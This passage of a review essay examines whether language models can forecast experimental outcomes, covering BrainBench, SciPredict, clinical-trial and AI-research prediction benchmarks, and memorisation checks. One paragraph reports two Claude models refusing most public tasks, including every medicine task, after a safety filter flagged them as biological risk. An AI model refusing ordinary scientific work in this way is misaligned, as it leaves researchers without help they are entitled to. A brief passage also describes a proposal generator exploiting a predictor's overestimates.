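Experiments on mice or battery electrolytes have no respondents for a model to simulate, so researchers either ask the model to predict the result directly or compare its perplexity on different versions of the result. BrainBench, the best-known early test, used perplexity.

### Choosing between two abstracts

Luo and colleagues had language models choose between a real neuroscience abstract and a copy with a different result, such as one that swapped the roles of two brain regions. The study appeared as a preprint in 2024 and later in *Nature Human Behaviour*.

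The 15 models came from families released in 2022 and 2023, such as Llama 2 and Falcon. They averaged 81.4%, while the 171 neuroscientists who took the same test averaged 63.4%. Every model beat the experts in all five subfields of neuroscience. The experts scored only 66.2% even on the fifth of judgments for which they rated their own expertise highest. Models with 7 billion weights did about as well as much larger ones, and versions trained for conversation did worse than their base models.

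The experts' 63.4% accuracy is the average for individuals working alone. Each expert judged nine pairs in an online session, drawn from all of neuroscience rather than the expert's own specialty. About five experts saw each pair. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of five would be right about 74% of the time. Experts probably find the same pairs hard, so the true figure would be lower, but the models would still lead a small panel by less than they lead one person.

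Corrected for guessing, the models' score is 0.63 and the experts' is 0.27. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts, so their score is good evidence that the models had learned which neuroscience results are plausible.

It is much weaker evidence that models could forecast a new experiment. A scientist planning a study first has to think of the possible results, usually more than two, rather than choose between two finished abstracts, one of which is true. Suppose a model picks the true result over any one false alternative 81.4% of the time. If these comparisons were independent, the model would rank the true result first 54% of the time with three false alternatives and 13% with ten. Real comparisons are correlated, so the model would do better than this, but its accuracy would still fall as the list grew.

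All 15 models and the experts were also right more often when they were more confident. Luo and colleagues measured each model's confidence by the gap in perplexity, sorted the pairs into 20 groups by that gap, and calculated the accuracy in each group. They call this pattern calibration, but a perplexity gap is not a probability, so the result shows only that a model's choice is more likely to be right when the gap is larger.

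### Producing the answer

SciPredict, which Sehwag and colleagues released in April 2026, is harder because forecasters have to produce their own answers to most of its questions. About 32% of the questions need a free-text answer and 28% need a number.

One of the free-text questions is about fear in mice. The mice received three electric shocks in a chamber and learned to fear it. The next day they spent 45 minutes there without shocks, which normally weakens the fear. During this session, the researchers used light to activate or inhibit nerve endings that release dopamine in the amygdala, a brain region involved in both fear and reward. They targeted the posterior part of the region in some mice and the anterior part in others. On the third day, they tested how much fear remained. They measured fear by how much time the mice spent frozen still. The forecaster has to predict the effect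 of each manipulation.

Activating the nerve endings in the posterior part made the fear fade faster and stay weaker the next day, and inhibiting them did the opposite. Activating those in the anterior part increased freezing late in the session and on the next day, while inhibiting them had no reliable effect.

BrainBench would turn this study into a single choice, perhaps between the real abstract and one that swaps the two parts of the amygdala. Someone who knew that the posterior neurons respond to reward and the anterior ones to threat could choose correctly. The SciPredict question has seven marking criteria, including that inhibiting the anterior endings had no effect. If an answer must meet all seven, a forecaster with an independent 80% chance of meeting each one would get the question right only 21% of the time.

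The numerical questions can be even stricter. One question is how far the output of a lithium niobate light modulator drifts over 16 minutes. The accepted range is 7.2 to 8.8 decibels, because the paper reported no margin of error and the question writers applied a default of 0.8 decibels either way. A forecaster who knew that these devices drift badly but answered 6 decibels would get no credit.

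Sehwag and colleagues tested 15 models, which answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly. Human experts answered about 20% correctly. The models generally did best on multiple-choice questions and worst on numerical ones. When the researchers removed the options from the multiple-choice questions and asked for free-text answers, accuracy fell for almost every model.

These percentages can't be compared with BrainBench's. Guessing scores 50% on BrainBench but only 10–13% on SciPredict. Experts also scored far lower on SciPredict (20%, compared with 63%), and the models tested on it were newer and more capable, so most of the difference in the models' scores must come from the tests. It makes more sense to compare models with experts on the same test. On average, models beat experts by 18 points on BrainBench, while the best model on SciPredict, Gemini 3 Pro, beat experts by about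 5.

### How good is the human baseline?

The model's 5-point lead over the experts is uncertain. The experts scored 8.8% in chemistry, 23.2% in biology and 26.0% in physics. These scores match 9 right answers out of 102, 47 out of 203 and 26 out of 100, which suggests that the experts answered each of the 405 questions once. If so, their overall score has a standard error of about 2 points from chance alone. The model's score has a similar standard error, so the lead is a little under two standard errors of the difference.

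The experts may also not have been specialised enough for the comparison. Sehwag and colleagues matched them to questions by subfield, and about three quarters had a doctorate. But the published list of participants' specialisms includes zoology for the questions on quantum and atomic physics, and observational oceanography for those on pharmacology. The breakdown of the group by degree and field is consistent with a total of 39 people, who would have had to cover 33 subfields with about ten questions each. Someone who has studied dopamine and fear for years might do much better on the mouse question than the average participant. The 20% is therefore best read as the score of a scientist from a neighbouring field, not as the limit of human forecasting.

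### Knowing which predictions to trust

Models and experts also rated each question's feasibility from 1 to 5, meaning how predictable the outcome was without running the experiment. Experts correctly answered about 5% of the questions they rated lowest and about 80% of those they rated highest. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% at every rating. Their confidence and difficulty ratings were hardly more informative about their accuracy.

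The experts were right on 20% of the questions overall. If they were right on 80% of the questions they gave the top rating and on at least 5% of the others, they gave that rating to no more than about a fifth of the questions. The true share is probably smaller, because their accuracy at the middle ratings was presumably above 5%. The experts were good at recognising a small set of predictable experiments, but they predicted few of the other results correctly.

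The models were more accurate on questions that experts rated as more feasible to predict, so the ratings reflect something about the questions and not only whether a particular expert knew the answer. A laboratory could use the ratings to decide which of a model's predictions to rely on. Some of the pattern may come from the question format, though, because experts may have rated multiple-choice questions as more feasible, and those are easier for everyone.

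On BrainBench, by contrast, models were more accurate when they were more confident. This may be because Luo and colleagues calculated confidence from token probabilities, whereas Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to rate their own confidence. A model's probabilities can contain information that its written ratings don't. The tests also used different models and questions, so a proper comparison would require both measures from the same model on the same questions.

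### Does the March 2025 date rule out recall?

Sehwag and colleagues turned off web search and assumed that no model's training data extended past 31 March 2025, the date after which all the papers appeared. But several of the models came out long after that date. They list the 15 model versions they tested, seven of which have a date in their name, including the five in the table.

| Forecaster | Date of version | Correct |
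|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 19.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 22.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 22.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 23.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 20.6% |
| Human experts | – | about 20% |

Developers usually stop adding training text some months before they release a model, but a model released in November or December 2025 could still have been trained on a paper from April or May of that year. The dates rule out recall only for the oldest models, such as o3-mini, which already existed when the first of these papers appeared.

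Any recall probably inflated these low scores very little, since GPT-5.2 scored less than 1 point higher than o3-mini despite being nearly a year newer and generally far more capable. An evaluator could check this more cleanly by scoring each model only on papers published after its own cutoff, which is possible because some questions come from papers posted as late as October 2025.

No model with a SciPredict score is newer than December 2025, so the test doesn't show what the models of late 2026 can do.

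### Newer models and unpublished experiments

In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models on a different task. They gave a model the full description of a set of related experiments, such as 13 versions of a chemical reaction that differ in one additive, and asked it to rank them by the measured outcome. The models worked as agents for up to eight hours and could search the web, write code and run simulations.

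The 100 public tasks come from papers published between January 2025 and August 2026. Another 16 come from experiments with unpublished results, so the models could not recall them or find them online. The score is the rank correlation between predicted and measured outcomes, which averages 0 for random rankings. The table gives results for six of the 13 combinations of model and settings, with the number of scored tasks in brackets.

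| Model | Published experiments | Unpublished experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.48 (44) | 0.42 (3) |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 0.43 (100) | 0.30 (12) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.42 (99) | 0.41 (14) |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 0.41 (100) | 0.32 (12) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 0.30 (95) | 0.26 (15) |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 0.23 (98) | 0.39 (15) |

A correlation of 0.43 would be quite useful for choosing what to test first. If a laboratory has 16 candidates whose outcomes are roughly normally distributed, the one that GPT-6 Astra ranks highest should on average be about three quarters of a standard deviation better than a random pick. With a perfect forecast, the gain would be 1.8 standard deviations. But 0.43 is an average, and the correlation varies widely between tasks. Even the best models do better than 95% of random rankings on only slightly more than half of the tasks.

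The public scores depend on how Tu and colleagues chose the tasks. They avoided outcomes that simply rise or fall with one variable, which are easy to predict, and outcomes that differ very little, which are nearly impossible to predict. They then selected most of the tasks partly by difficulty, which they judged mainly from GPT-6 Astra's scores in a pilot. So 0.43 is not an estimate of how well Astra would rank experiments picked at random from the literature.

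The unpublished experiments avoid this problem, because Tu and colleagues didn't use model scores to choose them. Twelve of the 13 combinations ranked them significantly better than chance. This is the clearest evidence so far that models can predict laboratory results they have never seen. The 16 tasks are less useful for comparing models, since they come from only four series of experiments. No two models differed detectably, and Qwen3.8 Max, which had the lowest score on the published experiments, had one of the higher scores on the unpublished ones.

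The models' accuracy depended heavily on what the laboratory measured. In one of the four series, chemists dissolved the same lithium salt in different solvents. Every model ranked the solutions accurately by conductivity, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.95. For the range of voltages that the same solutions could withstand, the correlations were between −0.55 and 0.07. What the models knew about these solvents was evidently enough to predict conductivity but didn't help them predict the voltage range.

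More computation didn't help. GPT-6 Astra typically took almost five times as long at maximum effort as at medium effort and scored no higher. In one task, all the models spent hours on quantum-chemical calculations to rank eight molecules by fluorescence yield, the share of absorbed light that a molecule re-emits. This yield depends on how strongly the molecule emits light and how much energy it loses in other ways. The five runs that ranked the molecules by these losses scored 0.55 to 0.88, while the four that relied mainly on the strength of emission scored between −0.50 and 0.17.

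The models were also still poor at predicting their own scores. In 63 runs, the model gave an expected score in its final report. The median expected score was 0.61, while the median actual score was 0.49, and the correlation between expected and actual scores was only 0.13. None of these runs used an OpenAI model, so these figures don't cover GPT-6 Astra.

Some of the best models often refuse to answer. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 56 of the 100 public tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 refused 69, because a safety filter flagged the tasks as a biological risk. The refusals included every task in medicine, so Opus 5.5's top score comes mostly from materials science.

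### Clinical trials

Forecasting whether a drug will work is harder to test fairly, because results come out through conferences, press releases and company accounts long before the official report. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CT Open*, built an automated search for the earliest mention of each trial's results and kept only trials with no results online before a set date. They checked 50 of these by hand, spending two to four hours on some, and found earlier results for only one, in a blurry photograph of a conference poster on LinkedIn.

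Most of the questions ask whether treated patients did significantly better on a particular outcome than the comparison group. There are 605 questions on trials whose results appeared after January 2025 and 857 on trials whose results appeared after August 2025. Simple statistical models and small neural networks, trained on past trials, did about as well as language models and sometimes better. Letting the language models look up similar completed trials gave small and inconsistent gains.

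This result is disappointing for the language models because the simpler methods were handicapped by older training data. Fewer than 9% of their training trials had started in 2020 or later, compared with almost 90% of the test trials. But a fair test on these questions requires a language model with a training cutoff before the results appeared, which excludes the strongest models of late 2026. Wang and colleagues designed CT Open to add new trials every three months, so that newer models can also make predictions before the results are out.

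Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, tested newer models on whether a late-stage cancer trial would run to completion. This differs from predicting whether the drug works, because a completed trial may still show that it doesn't, and trials can stop for other reasons. Lack of efficacy was the stated reason for only 16% of the stopped trials, compared with 28% for trouble recruiting patients.

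The score here is the AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen completed trial as more likely to finish than a randomly chosen stopped one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Trials | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 675 past trials, full record | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| The same trials without patient numbers | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 136 trials with a final status from December 2025 on, without patient numbers | 0.72 | 0.65 |

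Part of the high score on past trials came from the description itself, because the registry lists how many patients had enrolled before a stopped trial ended, often far fewer than planned. The ratio of actual to planned enrolment alone gives an AUC of 0.76. The models could also identify many of the past trials from their design. The last row is a fairer test, at least for GPT-5.5, whose training cutoff was 1 December 2025. Opus 5.5's cutoff was in June 2026, so it could have seen how some of the 136 trials ended. But its lead over GPT-5.5 was largest on the 43 trials whose outcomes neither model could have seen, and recall would have made the lead smaller there. Only nine of those 43 trials had stopped, so the size of the lead is very uncertain.

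Some of the models were much better at ranking trials than at estimating probabilities. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered 0% or 100% for 85% of the past trials. Its AUC on the full records was 0.77, but its mean squared error was 0.223, worse than the 0.185 from predicting the average completion rate for every trial. Fezzi fitted a curve to half of the trials and used it to rescale the forecasts for the other half, which cut the error to 0.148 and left the ranking almost unchanged.

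## Does training on past results improve prediction?

Fezzi used past results to correct forecasts that a model had already made. Researchers can also train the model on past results or put them in its prompt. AI research suits this approach because its experiments usually produce a score on a benchmark, a standard test that many papers use.

### Pairs of ideas from AI papers

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods, such as two ways of making a chatbot break its safety rules. Each pair was compared on at least three benchmarks, and the winner was the method that scored better on more of them. Both methods' results came from the same paper, since different papers often use different settings. A language model wrote descriptions of the methods without their results. For older methods, it worked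 from the papers that introduced them, because authors may describe competing methods briefly and unfairly.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas to predict which one won. Before each answer, a search program found and summarised related papers published before 1 June 2024, the model's training cutoff. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea published after that date. The fine-tuned system got 77% right. GPT-4.1 with the same search but no fine-tuning got 52%, about the same as other leading models of the time.

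Wen and colleagues' scoring makes it hard to judge their claim that the untrained models did no better than random guessing. They asked about each pair twice, swapping the order of the ideas, and marked the pair wrong if the two answers disagreed. Under this rule, a forecaster who tossed a coin for each answer would score 25%, one who always named the first idea would score 0%, and one who picked an idea at random and gave the same answer both times would score 50%. GPT-4.1's score of 52% is therefore at chance level only if its two answers always agreed. If they disagreed on a quarter of the pairs, it was right on about 69% of the rest.

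For the same reason, fine-tuning could raise a score considerably just by training a model to ignore the order of the ideas. But a model that has no information about the ideas still couldn't score above 50% this way, so the system must have learned something else as well.

Papers rarely propose a method that loses to its rivals, so Wen and colleagues checked whether the system had learned to pick the newer method. Its accuracy was similar when the older idea had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas also made little difference. They then had a language model suggest features that the system might favour, such as complexity, and kept 289 of them. On average, the system was right on 81% of the pairs in which the winner had more of a given feature and 69% of the rest. It seems to rely on such features somewhat, but it is usually right even when they don't point to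 the winner.

The researchers also compared the system with 25 experts in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle language. Five experts judged each of 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes on a pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (49%), and the system was right on 29 (64%). This lead of seven pairs is only about one and a half standard errors. The best expert on each topic, chosen with hindsight, reached only 60%, so the pairs were evidently hard for everyone.

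### Ideas that nobody had published

A further test used 35 unpublished ideas from an earlier project, half generated by a language model and half by NLP researchers. All were new prompting methods, which aim to improve a model's answers without changing the model itself. Other researchers had then carried them out, spending an average of 103 hours on each. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with the existing method it was meant to improve on and removed ties, which left 33 pairs.

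The system was right on 21 of the 33 pairs, or 63.6%. This is the cleanest of the tests because the system could not have recalled or looked up the results. It is also the least precise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 80%. Random guessing would get at least 21 pairs right about 8% of the time. Every pair compared a new idea with an existing method, so one of two fixed rules, always picking the new idea or always picking the existing method, would have been right on at least 17 pairs (52%).

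### A small model trained on leaderboards

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built a larger set of 11,488 pairs from 724 NLP leaderboards, which are public tables that rank methods by their scores on a benchmark. Each question is about the result on one benchmark rather than the majority result across several. They fine-tuned models with only 8 billion weights and used the same strict scoring as Wen and colleagues.

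| Model | NLP leaderboards | Other fields | Wen and colleagues' pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 25% | 13% | 20% |
| Qwen3 8B, trained to name the winner | 77% | 46% | 63% |
| Qwen3 8B, trained to reason first | 71% | 49% | 67% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 61% | 46% | – |

After fine-tuning, the small model beat GPT-5 by 16 points on the NLP leaderboards, but GPT-5 had not been trained on this task. On the test from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting molecular properties, the two models performed equally well.

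It is also unclear whether 49% on that test is better than chance. The trained models gave consistent answers on more than 85% of the NLP pairs. If the model that reasons first was consistent on 85% of the pairs from other fields, it was right on 58% of those, but if it was consistent on all of them, 49% is about what guessing would give. The 67% on Wen and colleagues' pairs is better evidence of transfer, because guessing can't be expected to score that high however consistent the model is. But the system Wen and colleagues trained on their own kind of pairs scored 77%.

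Mule and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro reword the winning idea, and accuracy hardly changed, so the models weren't relying on exact phrasing. The models also mostly kept their answer when the order of the two ideas changed. But nearly all of them favoured newer ideas on the pairs with the largest differences in score. Mule and colleagues suspect that this preference reflects the data, since newer ideas are often stronger.

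No idea appears in both the training and the test set, but the two sets share leaderboards and years. A model can learn which kinds of method do well on a leaderboard and use this to rank an entry it hasn't seen, which is easier than judging an idea published after the training data. Many of the papers are also old enough to have been in Qwen3's original training data.

The explanations give little idea of how the models chose. The version in the third row of the table often justified its choice by calling one idea "more recent", even though the descriptions contained no dates. Another version repeated the same few sentences before every answer and was still right 73% of the time on the NLP leaderboards. GPT-4.1 scored 48% when Wen and colleagues trained it on explanations it had written itself, and 77% when they trained it on the winners alone.

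### Newer models and records in the prompt

Models not trained on past results have since become clearly better than chance on a related task. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had three models propose and carry out 288 changes to machine-learning programs, for tasks such as predicting taxi fares. They asked for half of the changes to raise the score and half to lower it. Five models then read the code and the proposed change and predicted the new score. Claude Opus 5.5 got the direction right for 82% of the changes, GPT-6 Astra for 76% and Kimi K3, the weakest, for 69%. Always predicting an improvement would be much less accurate here than for published papers, though the models may have recognised some of the changes that were meant to lower the score.

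Opus 5.5's predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with the results and rose by 0.61 for every 1 that the results rose. Good forecasts vary less than results do, so this slope should be below 1. Bansal and colleagues instead take it as evidence that all five models underestimate large changes. In the other direction, the results rose by 0.70²/0.61 = 0.80 for every 1 that Opus's predictions rose, and by even less for the other models. By this measure, the models' predictions were somewhat too large.

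Even a strong model predicted better when given past results. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, put records of earlier experiments in Claude Opus 5's prompt without changing its weights. The experiments tested changes to how language models are trained or run. The average rank correlation between predicted and measured gains rose from 0.51 to 0.77 across five settings when the records came from the same setting (the same starting model, data and evaluation). It rose from 0.63 to 0.73 across a mostly different five settings when the records came only from other settings.

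The records contained information about which changes work. Showing the typical size of a gain could not by itself have improved the rank correlation, which ignores size. Records from other settings reduced the average error in predicted size by only 7%.

When Wang and colleagues compared 13 models in one setting, the weakest model with records of past results ranked the experiments slightly better than the strongest model without them (correlations of 0.64 and 0.62). Raising reasoning effort from low to maximum increased the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at low effort increased it to 0.89.

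Simple statistical methods could also use records from the same setting, but not records from elsewhere. One method predicts a change's effect from the most similar past changes. Across settings, its average rank correlation was 0.36, well below Opus 5's 0.63 without any records. In one case, it predicted that a variant of a training technique called Muon would help because similar changes had helped elsewhere. But this setting already used Muon, and the variant made the model worse. Opus 5 had predicted almost exactly this loss without any records.

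Records can also go out of date. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a predictor of this kind to train a second model to propose improvements, rewarding it for proposals with high predicted gains. This reward favours proposals that the predictor overestimates. As the proposals changed, a predictor with a fixed set of records eventually ranked them less accurately than chance. When the researchers regularly ran some of the top-rated proposals and added the results to the records, the rankings stayed largely accurate.

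### Training on people's answers

Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, built a dataset of 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in 210 experiments, all from one American programme that runs studies on nationally representative samples. They fine-tuned two open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, to predict a person's answer from their demographic profile, the text they had read and the question.

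In the abstract in the conference proceedings, Kolluri and colleagues report that Qwen's predictions became "36% more aligned" with people's answers in wholly unseen studies. They measure alignment by comparing the distributions of predicted and real answers in each condition and calculating how far, on average, the predicted answers would have to move along a scale from 0 to 1 for the two distributions to match. The 36% refers to the fall in this distance, not to an improvement in predicted treatment effects. The full text of another version gives a fall of 26%, from 0.205 to 0.151.

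The improvement depends heavily on the training data. The table gives the distances for Llama 3 8B, using the fine-tuned version that did best on each test.

| Held out from training | Before | After | Reduction | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some conditions of a study | 0.219 | 0.063 | 71% | 0.180 |
| Some questions of a study | 0.224 | 0.114 | 49% | 0.165 |
| Whole studies | 0.219 | 0.153 | 30% | 0.203 |

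Before training, Llama predicted less accurately than a uniform guess, which spreads answers evenly over the scale and requires no knowledge of the study. Part of each reduction in error therefore only brings Llama up to the level of that guess.

The 71% is the least informative about treatment effects, because a model trained on answers to the same question from other conditions of the study can score well without predicting the effect of the new text. In the tax experiment, the promise of school meals raised support by 5 points out of 100. If it shifted everyone's answers equally, using the answers to the short message as the prediction for the long message would give a distance of only 0.05, plus some chance error. That is about as good as the fine-tuned model's 0.063, even though it amounts to predicting that the promise had no effect.

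Training seems to have taught the models how widely people's answers vary. In unseen studies, the standard deviation on the 0 to 1 scale was 0.192 for human answers, 0.195 for the fine-tuned Llama's and 0.154 for GPT-4o's. Qwen's accuracy at predicting individuals fell from 72.9% to 69.5%, which is to be expected when a model stops giving everyone a safe answer near the middle.

### Knowledge of the field, typical effects or the format

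Training could help by adding knowledge of the field, by showing the usual size and direction of effects, or by making the model familiar with the format of the task. Researchers can isolate the first by training a model on a field's papers without any examples of the task. Luo and colleagues made BrainGPT this way, training Mistral 7B further on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022. These papers are older than the abstracts in BrainBench, the test in which a model chooses between a real and an altered abstract, so the two sets don't overlap.

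BrainGPT's accuracy on BrainBench was 3 percentage points higher than Mistral's, a difference of about six of the 200 expert-written pairs, which could easily be luck. The significance test that Luo and colleagues describe shows that perplexity changed on the real abstracts, but perplexity may have changed just as much on the altered ones. Mistral may also have already been trained on most of the papers used to tune BrainGPT. When the researchers trained small models from scratch on only those papers, the smallest scored 63%, about the same as the human experts, and the largest scored 72%. Training on a field's literature can therefore teach a model a lot about which results are plausible, even if more such training adds little to a model already trained on a wide range of text.

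Wen and colleagues' results also suggest that knowledge of the field matters. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5, whose training data end in 2021, on the same pairs as GPT-4.1, its accuracy rose only from 45% to 54%. If the pairs had mainly taught the format or a simple rule for spotting winners, GPT-3.5 should have gained much more. But GPT-3.5 is also a weaker model, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of recent knowledge from that of general ability. Model size alone doesn't determine accuracy after training, since on Mule and colleagues' leaderboards Qwen3 8B reached 77% and Llama 3.1 8B only 56% after the same training.

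A researcher could measure the effect of the format directly by training a second copy of the model on the same pairs with the winners assigned at random. This copy would learn how to answer and to ignore the order of the ideas in each pair, but it would learn nothing about which ideas work. The difference between the two copies' scores would be due to the real results.

The vaccination trials show how training on past results can teach a model the wrong thing. Batistoni and colleagues fine-tuned models on 87,680 individual records from eight experiments and six surveys, then asked them to predict vaccination rates in Sweden and Ghana. Many of the predictions moved towards 30%, the average rate in the training records. These records could hardly have taught the models that cash incentives work. Only two of the cash incentives had data on actual behaviour. One raised vaccination by 1 point,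 and the other appeared to lower it by 14 points because of a labelling error.

When Batistoni and colleagues instead trained the models on a fifth of the Ghanaian trial, the models mainly learned which villages had high vaccination rates. The village explained 96–99% of the variation in their predictions, and this was of little use for other villages. The researchers kept each village in either the training set or the test set. The models would have looked far more accurate if people from the same villages had been in both. The researchers also fitted ordinary regressions to the data used for fine-tuning. In 72 comparisons on new participants, the language model was more accurate than the regression once and less accurate 26 times, with no clear difference in the other 45.

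In the AI experiments, by contrast, Opus 5 with records from the same setting beat the statistical methods in all five settings. The AI and vaccination studies differ in field and model, and also in the kind of record they use. Each AI record links a description of a change to its measured effect, whereas each vaccination record links one person to one outcome. Batistoni and colleagues therefore recommend training on collections of interventions and their effects. Such collections would contain far fewer examples than records of individuals. Kolluri and colleagues' 2.9 million responses cover 5,998 combinations of a condition and a question, for 1,197 questions. If one condition per question is the control, there are about 4,800 treatment effects to learn from.

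## Are the models recalling published results?

Recalling published results helps a model score well on old experiments but doesn't help it predict new ones. Researchers want to know whether a model can predict results it has never seen, and how much recall adds to its scores on results it may have seen. A test can work well for one of these questions and be nearly useless for the other.

### Studies that came out after the cutoff

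The simplest test is to compare accuracy on studies from before and after the training cutoff. In the 2024 version of the 70-experiment study, Hewitt and colleagues found that GPT-4's predictions correlated with the observed effects at 0.90 for unpublished studies and 0.74 for published ones. In the 2026 version, published in *Nature*, they again found high correlations for studies not yet published or posted online by the cutoff.

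The correlation of 0.90 is good evidence that GPT-4 can predict survey experiments without recalling their results. Recall may still have helped with the studies GPT-4 might have read about, even though the correlation was lower for those. A correlation also depends on how much the effects vary, and the two groups of studies may differ in that.

Suppose every prediction equals the observed effect plus an independent error. If the effects have a standard deviation of s_o and the errors one of s_e, then

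r = s_o / √(s_o² + s_e²).

| Studies | Spread of effects | Error | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished | 10 | 5 | 0.89 |
| Published, no recall | 5 | 5 | 0.71 |
| Published, recall removes a fifth of the error | 5 | 4 | 0.78 |
| Published, recall removes half of the error | 5 | 2.5 | 0.89 |

With the same error of 5 points, the correlation is 0.89 when the effects have a spread of 10 and 0.71 when they have a spread of 5. If the published studies have the narrower spread and the unpublished ones the wider, recall could reduce the error on the published studies by a fifth and their correlation would still be well below that of the unpublished ones. Recall would have to halve the error for the two correlations to be equal.

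If the prediction errors were equally large in both groups, the effects in the unpublished studies would have to vary about 1.9 times as much as those in the published studies to produce correlations of 0.90 for the unpublished studies and 0.74 for the published ones. A few unpublished studies with unusually strong treatments could create that much extra variation. Chance may also have contributed. If the 70 studies were split evenly and each counted as one observation, the gap between the two correlations would be about two standard errors.

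Rescaling all predictions by the same factor and then comparing the size of the errors in the two groups would avoid the problem with the spread. It would still not isolate the effect of recall, because one group of studies may be harder to predict for other reasons.

*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* applies the same test to papers from economics journals. Chen, Hu and Lu used a version of GPT-4o with a training cutoff of October 2023, and it was most accurate on papers from 2024. They concluded that recall was less of a concern.

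This evidence is weaker than the archive's. The 276 papers cover 25 years, an average of only 11 a year. If accuracy varies between papers with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the average for 11 papers has a standard error of 9 points, so the comparison might easily miss a 10-point gain from recall on older papers. Publication year is also a poor guide to when a result became public, because economists usually circulate working papers long before journals publish them. GPT-4o may have been trained on earlier versions of many of the 2024 papers.

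### Results that become public early

Researchers release material about their studies before publishing them, and some of it contains the results. A working paper or conference abstract normally reports the finding, and a press release, a funder's annual report or a slide from a talk may do so too. In *CT Open*, the test on clinical trials, the result that the automated search missed was in a photograph of a conference poster.

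A registration or proposal written before data collection can't contain the result, but it usually states a hypothesis, which may be enough for a model to predict the direction of the effect. A proposal may also describe a pilot study, whose result is a rough indication of the main one. In Vivalt's study, having seen the registered plan in training would add little, because the models received it as part of the question. But when a model simulates participants, it is supposed to receive only what a respondent would see, and a hypothesis remembered from training could push the simulated answers in the expected direction.

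Early leaks are unlikely to explain GPT-4's 0.90 on the unpublished survey experiments. They could do so only if results from a large share of those studies had been online in a form the model could connect with the questionnaire text in its prompt. Leaks are a more serious concern for drug trials, where companies have to inform investors, and for economics, where researchers normally announce findings in working papers.

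The cutoff can also be uncertain. Fezzi collected the published cutoffs of four models for her study of cancer trials. DeepSeek gives no cutoff for V4.1 Flash. Google gives March 2026 for Gemini 3.6 Flash but notes that the data may end in January 2025 in some domains. Training data also contains less about the months just before any cutoff, because people keep writing about an event for years after it happens. A result from shortly before the cutoff may therefore be missing.

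Companies also change which model they serve under a given name. Fezzi requested Gemini 3.5 Flash in two rounds of testing a few days apart in October 2026. By the second round, Google was serving 3.6 Flash under the same identifier, and accuracy on the same trials rose noticeably. An evaluator who looks up the training cutoff of the model they requested may therefore have the wrong date.

### Traces of memorised text

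Luo and colleagues had the token probabilities for BrainBench, their test on neuroscience abstracts, so they could look for signs of memorisation. They compared each passage's perplexity (how unexpected it is to the model) with how much the compression program zlib could shrink it.

A passage can have low perplexity simply because it is repetitive. Zlib compression provides a check on this. It replaces repeated strings with shorter codes and has no training data, so how much it shrinks a passage depends only on how repetitive the passage is. Suppose two passages compress equally well, but one has a perplexity of 10 and the other 1.5. Repetition doesn't explain the difference, so the model was probably trained on the second passage's exact wording. Such passages have a high ratio of compressed size to perplexity.

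The researchers used Lincoln's Gettysburg Address, which must appear many times in any large collection of web pages, as an example of a memorised text. Its ratio showed signs of memorisation, but the ratios of the BrainBench abstracts did not.

That isn't reassuring, because the ratio apparently can't detect an abstract that the model has read only once or twice. The training data are public for some of the models, so the researchers could compare the ratios for passages known to be in the data with those for passages known not to be. The two sets of ratios overlapped heavily. Luo and colleagues suspect that models store scientific articles as general patterns, not word for word, because articles seldom repeat in the training data. The ratios would overlap just as much if the models had kept some specific information about each article, but too little for the ratio to detect.

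A small amount of specific information about a paper could affect a model's choice between two abstracts. Suppose an abstract has 250 tokens, 10 of which differ between the true and altered versions. If having read the paper makes the model assign each of the 10 true tokens a probability 20% higher than it otherwise would, the perplexity of the true abstract falls by only 0.7%, from 10 to about 9.93, which is too small a change to detect with the ratio. But the probability of the true version relative to the altered one rises by a factor of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6, which would be enough to decide many close cases.

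Luo and colleagues also found that the models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on those from later in the year, even though early papers are more likely to have had a preprint in the training data. This check is reasonable but imprecise. The 200 expert-written pairs give about 20 per month, and at 81% accuracy the score for 20 pairs has a standard error of almost 9 percentage points. Averaging over 15 models adds less precision than one might expect, because the same pairs tended to be difficult for different models. The average rank correlation between two models' results was 0.75, compared with 0.15 between a model and the human experts.

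A more direct test would be to build pairs from abstracts known to be either in or outside the training data, and compare accuracy on the two groups. That would measure how much training on a paper improves accuracy, instead of looking for memorised wording.

### Asking for the result outright

An evaluator can also name the study and ask the model what it found. When Horton asked GPT-3 for the percentages in some well-known choice experiments, it gave the wrong ones.

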